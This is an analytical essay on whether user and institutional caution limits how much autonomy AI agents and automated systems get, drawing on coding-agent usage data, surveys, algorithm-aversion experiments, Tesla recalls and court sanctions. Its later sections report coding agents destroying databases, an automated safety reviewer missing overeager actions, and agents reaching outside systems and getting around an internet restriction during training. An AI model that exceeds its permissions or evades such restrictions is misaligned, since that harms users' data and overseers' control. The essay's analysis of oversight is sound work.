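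A rare mistake can cause a larger total loss than a common one. If 20% of users skip a check that would have saved an average of $5, the loss averages $1 per user. If one user in 1,000 skips a check that would have saved an average of $5,000, it averages $5 per user. But how common over-delegation is still affects whether human caution limits autonomy. If over-delegation is rare and costly, most people may still be cautious enough to limit autonomy, and a company or regulator could prevent much of the harm by restricting a few dangerous uses. If it is common on tasks where errors are costly, the claim that the typical user's caution limits autonomy is false.

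## Evidence that people delegate too little

Users may also limit AI systems even when no institution requires it. Usage records, surveys of programmers and experiments with forecasting software all suggest that ordinary people restrict automated systems, sometimes to their own disadvantage.

### Deployment overhang

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. It noted that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but that only about one turn in 1,000 in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes.

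The first figure is about seven times the second, but as Anthropic points out, they are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran before it stopped. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn could contain seven hours of human work. METR also tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real consequences. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two measures, yet it concludes in the main text that together they suggest models get less latitude than they can handle.

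Even a fair comparison would not show that people should check less, because an agent with a 50% success rate is unreliable. Suppose an expert needs an hour to check the agent's attempt at a five-hour task, and must redo the task from scratch if the attempt failed. Delegating the task and checking the result takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours on average, so an expert who does the task by hand is delegating too little. Skipping the check, however, would leave the expert with bad work half the time.

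Anthropic also had evidence that does not depend on METR's figure. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without the jumps expected at each new release if the models' ability were the only limit. Existing models could therefore probably have worked longer than users let them, although users may also have brought bigger tasks, and the product was improving. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have been intervening more than they needed to, but better models would also need less help, and Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

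Turns are also short for reasons other than human caution. Many requests are small, and a user who gets a one-line fix in 45 seconds isn't withholding autonomy. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If Anthropic trained it to ask fewer questions, turns would get longer even if users stayed just as cautious.

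Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, which runs to April 2026, shows that users who seemed to be experts at a task handed over more work per request than apparent novices, though it does not update the 42-minute figure. Each request led to about 12 actions by the agent for experts and about five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who get the most work out of each request also tend to be better at judging the result. Novices may be delegating too little, or their instructions may be too vague for the agent to get very far.

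These figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably have the most autonomy when they run without a user in the conversation, so the 42-minute figure probably overstates the overhang. But newer models can complete longer tasks, so the overhang may have grown since February.

### What cautious developers report

*Agents on a leash* reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals that Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, ran in late April 2026. Sixty percent said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Their main concerns were accuracy and security.

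It is unclear how many of these people were limiting an agent they used. Only 59% of respondents used agents at work, and Stack Overflow does not make clear whether the others answered the autopilot question. If the others all answered "rarely" or "never", they would account for 41 of the 63 percentage points, and only about 37% of agent users would have given either answer.

People's concerns did not stop agents from spreading. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used agents at work. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47% between the two surveys. But the share who used no AI tools rose from 14% to 21%, so some people may have been moving away from AI. The two surveys had different samples, which could explain part of each change.

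For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. They asked the 99 about their most recent task and which tasks they preferred to do with or without an agent. None of the 99 considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for producing code that needs no checking or changes, and five said they were suitable.

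In one observational study, developers gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per request. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine, all working in their own area of expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three working on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily read the code, though they watched the agent's decisions and tested the program. Code is harder to read in an unfamiliar area, which gave these three more reason to skip reading it and made them more likely to miss mistakes.

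Huang and colleagues deliberately surveyed people interested in AI, which makes the respondents' caution more striking. But only 6% of those invited responded, and developers may check more carefully when researchers are watching.

It is also unclear whether this caution was excessive. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which using AI slowed experienced open-source developers down by 19%. If an agent slows its user down, it is sensible not to delegate to it. However, one developer they observed said that agents had helped him finish a migration in three days, when it would probably have taken him two weeks without them, and he did not think anyone had found a bug since.

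The largest survey asked about code rather than caution. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the programming-tools company asked more than 15,000 professional developers, between May and July, what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month came entirely from agents. They also gave the percentages they had written with some AI assistance and with none. On average, agents wrote about 47% of the code. JetBrains sorted the developers into three groups:

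| Group | Share of developers | Average share of their code written by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% |

Agentic coders, the heavy users, are a minority of developers, but they would account for about 55% of agent-written code if every developer produced the same amount of code.

These percentages do not measure how much autonomy the agents had, because JetBrains did not ask who checked the code. A developer who has an agent write all the code but reads every line gives it less autonomy than one who writes half the code by hand and merges the agent's half unread. The answers are also rough estimates from memory. JetBrains discarded the least realistic ones, but the averages for the three kinds of code still add up to 112%, partly because respondents chose from ranges.

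People may also be less cautious than they say. By Anthropic's count, most Claude Code users have turned off at least some approval prompts. This is consistent with the Stack Overflow survey, because the two groups of people are different and someone who turned off prompts once can honestly say they rarely do it. But a developer might also report blocking unapproved changes because they forgot a rule they wrote months earlier that approves almost every command in advance. Researchers could find out how often this happens by surveying developers and checking their settings.

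### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Experiments can show under-delegation more clearly than surveys because the researchers know which choice would have worked out better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a human forecaster and a more accurate statistical model.

In the first experiment, 361 participants and a model used the same data about real business-school students to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates. Participants were randomly assigned to see the model's results on 15 practice forecasts, see their own, see both, or skip the practice. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

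Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This happened in all four experiments that made the comparison. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. Even they were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on the human.

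People can overestimate a model's accuracy and still use it too little. In another experiment, 1,036 people had to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Those who skipped the practice expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. The true number was six. Even the people who had seen the model make mistakes overestimated it, yet many of them still chose their own forecasts, which were much worse.

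Algorithm aversion could limit the autonomy of AI systems only where people notice the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every practice forecast, and expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm if its errors stay hidden. A lawyer won't find out that a citation is invented unless somebody looks it up. The participants also had to choose between the algorithm and a human forecaster, whereas a lawyer can use an AI system and check its work. Control seems to matter too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

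Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

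weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a person's weight, then gave them advice and let them revise the guess. A participant who ignored the advice scored 0, and one who adopted it completely scored 1. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move up by about nine pounds for the algorithm and six for people. Participants also relied more on an algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

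The participants who trusted the algorithm more still relied on it too little. They moved less than halfway toward its advice, but they would have done better to adopt it outright, because it was the average of 415 people's guesses and was within a pound of the truth.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that most participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the algorithm. People may start out fairly willing to rely on an algorithm, then lose confidence when they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement instead of a stranger's. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Boston University's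 *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another possible explanation, that people are more open to algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves.

*In Praise of Computation* reports that, across a range of settings, about half of people preferred a human and about half preferred an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, though many others did not.

### Too much and too little in one population

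If people differ this much, some may delegate too much even if many delegate too little. Suppose 100 developers each give a coding agent ten tasks a day. The agent makes a harmful error in 1% of tasks, and a check costs $5 and catches every error. On eight of each developer's tasks, an error would cost $100, so a check prevents an average loss of $1 and isn't worth making. The other two tasks involve a live database, where an error would cost $20,000, so a check prevents an average loss of $200.

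| What the developers do | Number of developers | Share of tasks left unchecked | Avoidable cost per day for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 60 | 0% | $1,920 |
| Check only the database tasks | 30 | 80% | $0 |
| Check nothing | 10 | 100% | $3,900 |

The best policy would leave 80% of tasks unchecked, but these developers leave only 34% unchecked on average. By that measure they are much too cautious, and a survey would find that 90% of them always check the dangerous tasks. Yet the ten careless developers destroy about one database every five days. They cause twice as much avoidable loss as the 60 who check everything, and the time those 60 waste on unnecessary checks doesn't restore the lost data.

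The average can also hide over-delegation when nobody is unusually reckless. If all 100 developers checked a random half of their tasks, they would leave 50% unchecked, well below 80%, but each would leave one database task unchecked every day. The total avoidable cost would be $21,100 a day, compared with $5,820 in the table.

Whether closing a deployment overhang helps therefore depends on which checks people drop. The avoidable cost would fall to $3,900 a day if the 60 cautious developers stopped checking routine tasks but still checked the rest, and rise to $27,300 if they stopped checking altogether.

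## Whether failures lead to tighter limits

People may give an AI system too much autonomy at first and still end up within safe limits, if accidents lead them, their employers or regulators to hold back. A brake that acts only after accidents may still be a brake. Testing this means asking three things about each failure:

- Did anybody respond?
- Did users then behave differently?
- Did the harm per use fall?

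A failure can prompt a response without changing behaviour, as when a regulator orders a fix and drivers work around it. Harm per use can also fall because the software got better, even if users are no more careful than before.

Total harm is a poor guide to whether AI systems have too much autonomy, because people use them more every year. If coding agents destroy 10 databases in 1,000 jobs one year and 20 in 5,000 jobs the next, the losses double but the rate per job falls from 1% to 0.4%. Even at the lower rate, the agents still have too much autonomy if the remaining losses are large enough to justify a check.

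Punishment and warnings after a failure reduce harm only by changing what users do. A redesign can make users' carelessness less dangerous, and withdrawing permission removes the opportunity for it. Both depend on the caution of a vendor or regulator, so someone who doubts that users' caution limits autonomy can still accept that redesigns and withdrawals work.

### What the Autopilot recall changed

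On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 American cars, which covered every model it had equipped with Autopilot. Its filing conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that the cars downloaded. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts:

| Problem | What the update did |
|---|---|
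| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer was off | Offered a setting in which overriding the steering also turns off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Demanded more attention as the car approached traffic controls there |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Monitored them more closely just after activation |
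| Drivers stopped paying attention later | Suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The suspension was the only measure that withdrew permission from anyone, and it applied only to drivers the car had repeatedly flagged. Tesla monitored drivers more closely off the highway but did not block Autopilot there, so it would presumably still have worked on the road where the Williston driver died.

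The setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Many people never change a default, so this part of the remedy may have reached few of the drivers who needed it.

### NHTSA's inquiry into the fix

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall had worked. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it did so because cars with the update had crashed, the agency's first tests had raised concerns, and part of the remedy was optional and reversible. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

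NHTSA had found 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden Autosteer. Federal reports listed 216 crashes of these three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. At that rate, about 75 would have occurred between the recall and the inquiry. Twenty is far fewer, but many cars had the update for only part of that time, and the count was preliminary.

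The mix of crash types is also inconclusive. If the update had mainly made drivers watch the road, frontal collisions should have become a smaller share. They made up 45% of the 20 crashes, compared with 31% of the 216, but 20 crashes are too few to show a trend.

The agency's test centre also compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. This does not rule out an improvement when the camera could see the driver. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

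NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could answer the questions about behaviour and harm. It asked for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separated by whether the car had the update. Dividing crash counts by those miles would give crash rates. It also asked for the number of suspensions and warnings to hold the wheel. Those counts would be harder to interpret, because a stricter monitor issues more warnings even if the driver behaves exactly as before.

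Even the crash rates would be incomplete, because Tesla does not learn of every crash. NHTSA had already concluded that this left the true rate of Autopilot crashes uncertain.

Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. In late August NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024). In October 2025, a CBT News report on a new investigation of Full Self-Driving described Autopilot as still under investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

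NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number of cars that have received the update at 2,007,492, or 98.8% of those recalled. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate shows that Tesla delivered the fix but doesn't show whether it worked. Regulators and Tesla clearly responded to the crashes, but the public still can't tell whether drivers became more attentive or Autopilot became safer per mile.

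### Looser limits after the recall

The recall tightened the controls on Autopilot, but Tesla was moving its customers to Full Self-Driving, which does more of the driving. In April 2024, the month the inquiry opened, Tesla cut the price of a Full Self-Driving subscription in the United States from $199 to $99 a month. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product there. Limiting one product does little to restrict how much autonomy drivers use if they switch to another that does more of the driving, though we don't know how many switched because of the limits.

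Tesla still told drivers to supervise Full Self-Driving, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, was less strict. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state. According to Ashraf's *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*, Musk made the statement in the same week that news emerged of NHTSA's questions about cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes.

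The remark weakens Tesla's own instruction to supervise the software, though it does not prove that Tesla relaxed its monitoring or that anyone texted because of it. A looser rule could be justified if the software had become reliable enough to need less supervision, but CBT News reported that NHTSA knew of at least six cases in which a car using Full Self-Driving had entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver reading a text would struggle to prevent such a crash.

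European regulators have also been permitting more automation, though they decide before the public gets the software. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Full Self-Driving in April 2026, and Germany backed approval across the European Union in October. The EU-wide vote will be in December at the earliest. After Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

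American regulators have kept opening investigations. But nearly three years after the recall, the driver in the Fairfield crash said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. If he was right, the stricter rules for Autopilot had not produced adequate monitoring in its successor.

### Fixing the software instead of the driver

Some corrections don't require drivers to change. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, and CBT News reports that Tesla took corrective action there. Such a fix makes the software more reliable at that junction, so the same inattention by drivers does less harm.

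Tesla did something similar on a larger scale with Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA had received reports of about 100 crashes, mostly into parked cars, garage doors and gates. None caused an injury. Tesla released updates meant to better detect obstacles and blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026.

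This is a plausible but unproven example of correction. NHTSA decided that the crashes were too rare and minor to justify further action, not that the updates had reduced them. With so little at stake, letting the car park itself may have been reasonable even before the updates.

Software fixes can also fall short when there is no driver to blame. Waymo, whose caution Narayanan and Kapoor credit for its success, recalled its driverless taxis because they drove past stopped school buses. The company finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its investigation happened after that date, and it has opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The update didn't eliminate the problem, though the count doesn't show that it got worse, because Waymo's cars may have been driving more miles by then and more people may have been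 looking out for violations.

### From standing orders to statewide rules

Courts have responded to invented citations mainly with punishment and warnings. In 2023, the year of the *Mata* ruling, some American judges began issuing standing orders on AI, and Judge Wang issued one in Colorado in 2025. A standing order sets rules for the cases before a particular judge, so a lawyer might have to disclose the use of AI in one courtroom but not in the next.

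The newer rules cover whole states. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Demir notes that California already requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that deal with invented output. The State Bar of California has also proposed amending its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The Texas proposal would require everyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings.

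Of the 2,203 court matters that Demir took from Charlotin's database, 933 (about 42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point. A lawyer could make that mistake and still comply with a rule that only requires cited cases to exist. The California proposal also covers fewer people than the Texas one, because a professional rule binds lawyers but not the pro se litigants who account for most of the recorded American cases.

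The new rules don't change a lawyer's basic duty very much. Before any state adopted a special rule for AI, lawyers in federal court already certified that they had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and courts punished those who hadn't. The new rules remind lawyers of this duty when they sign and make ignorance a weaker excuse.

### Why more cases do not show that sanctions fail

It is tempting to conclude from the growing number of cases that lawyers ignore the penalties. But rearranging the earlier formula for unchecked filings shows that the number caught, *C*, depends on four things:

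*C* = *N* × *u* × *q* × *k*

Sanctions are supposed to reduce the unchecked share, *u*. But the number of AI-assisted filings (*N*), the chance that an unchecked one contains a fabrication (*q*) and the share of fabrications that courts catch (*k*) can also change. Suppose sanctions persuade half of the careless filers to start checking. If AI use triples over the same period and courts catch twice the share of fabrications, the number of cases will still triple. Without the sanctions, it would have risen sixfold.

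Both increases are plausible, because more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and opponents and judges now know what an invented citation looks like. Likewise, the recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts could be due to better models rather than sanctions, since better models would reduce *q* even if lawyers were no more careful.

Researchers could use Florida's new rule to separate these effects. They could draw random filings from before and after it took effect, look up every citation, and do the same in a state that made no change. Better models should help both states about equally, so any extra improvement in Florida would be evidence that the rule worked. If 2% of filings contained a fabrication and the rule halved that share, detecting the drop in Florida alone would take about 2,300 filings from each period, and comparing it with another state would take more.

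Another possible test is whether lawyers offend again after courts punish them. In Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, only five lawyers appeared more than once. The penalties may have made the others careful, but many had little time to offend again before her sample ended in October 2025, and courts might have missed it if they did. If courts catch one in ten briefs with fabrications, a lawyer who files three more has a 73% chance of escaping detection each time.

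Some lawyers are evidently still not checking AI output. Demir mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted not checking statements of law taken from a Westlaw AI tool. Because this happened after more than three years of publicity and sanctions, it is good evidence that the response has not reached everybody, but it doesn't show how many people the response did reach.

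Legal publishers have reduced one risk by changing how they display invented cases and citations. The judge in *Mata* attached an invented decision to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first copied the decision's full text into their databases and added links to its citations, which led to more fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both services now place a warning above rulings that discuss suspect citations, and they aim not to link to those citations.

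By June 2026 only one other court had cited the invented decision, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer. Other courts had cited *Mata* itself more than 260 times. So the publishers seem to have kept at least one fake case from spreading, without relying on lawyers to be careful, but they can't stop a language model from inventing another.

### Redesigned coding tools

After the losses at SaaStr and PocketOS, Replit separated development data from production data and Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions. Both changes protect even users who did not learn from the accidents. They should reduce the harm from a mistaken command, but measuring the reduction would require figures for losses per project before and after each change.

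Grigorev has reviewed every Terraform plan himself since the accident. But he lost two and a half years of data in it, so his reaction is weak evidence that developers who only read about it also became more careful.

Anthropic now offers automated approval as a safer substitute for letting Claude Code act without approval. The automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions in the company's test.

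This mode is in some respects stricter than what it replaces. When users switch it on, Claude Code drops any of their rules that let the agent run arbitrary commands. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person. If nobody is there, the software ends the run.

But the mode also makes it easier to leave the agent unattended. Changes to files inside the project go through without review, because version control can usually reverse them. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it seldom interrupts legitimate work. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

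Whether switching to the automated reviewer tightens control depends on what each user did before. By Anthropic's count, about a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 overeager actions, spread evenly across all sessions. About 250 would get through in the sessions with checks bypassed, even if people approving actions by hand caught all the others. With the automated reviewer in every session, about 170 would get through, so on these assumptions, switching everyone to it would tighten control overall.

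Harm could still increase if the people who bypassed all checks mostly worked in sandboxes and the people who approved every action worked on live databases. About 128 of the 170 actions that now get through would then be in sessions where careful users had previously stopped every such action. Anthropic says the reviewer is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. But because the reviewer is becoming the default, some people working on such infrastructure will use it without having considered the difference.

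Users may also respond to a safer tool by asking more of it. The reviewer cuts the number of overeager actions that get through by 83% for someone who previously bypassed every check. If that person then gave the agent six times as many tasks of the same kind, the number getting through would be slightly higher than before. The harm per task would be much lower, and the extra work might well be worth it, but the person would have granted more autonomy in total.

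### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have also cut back what they allow their own systems to do. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

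In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company then paused more of the work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence for the institutional version of the willingness brake, because the companies gave up valuable time while competing with each other. They are weaker evidence that the correction lasted. The September incident came within weeks of OpenAI restarting its largest run, so the safeguards added over the summer did not prevent every escape. They may still have made escapes rarer. To show that, the companies would have to publish how many test and training runs they conduct as well as how many go wrong, and allow for closer monitoring after the summer, which would have uncovered incidents they previously missed.
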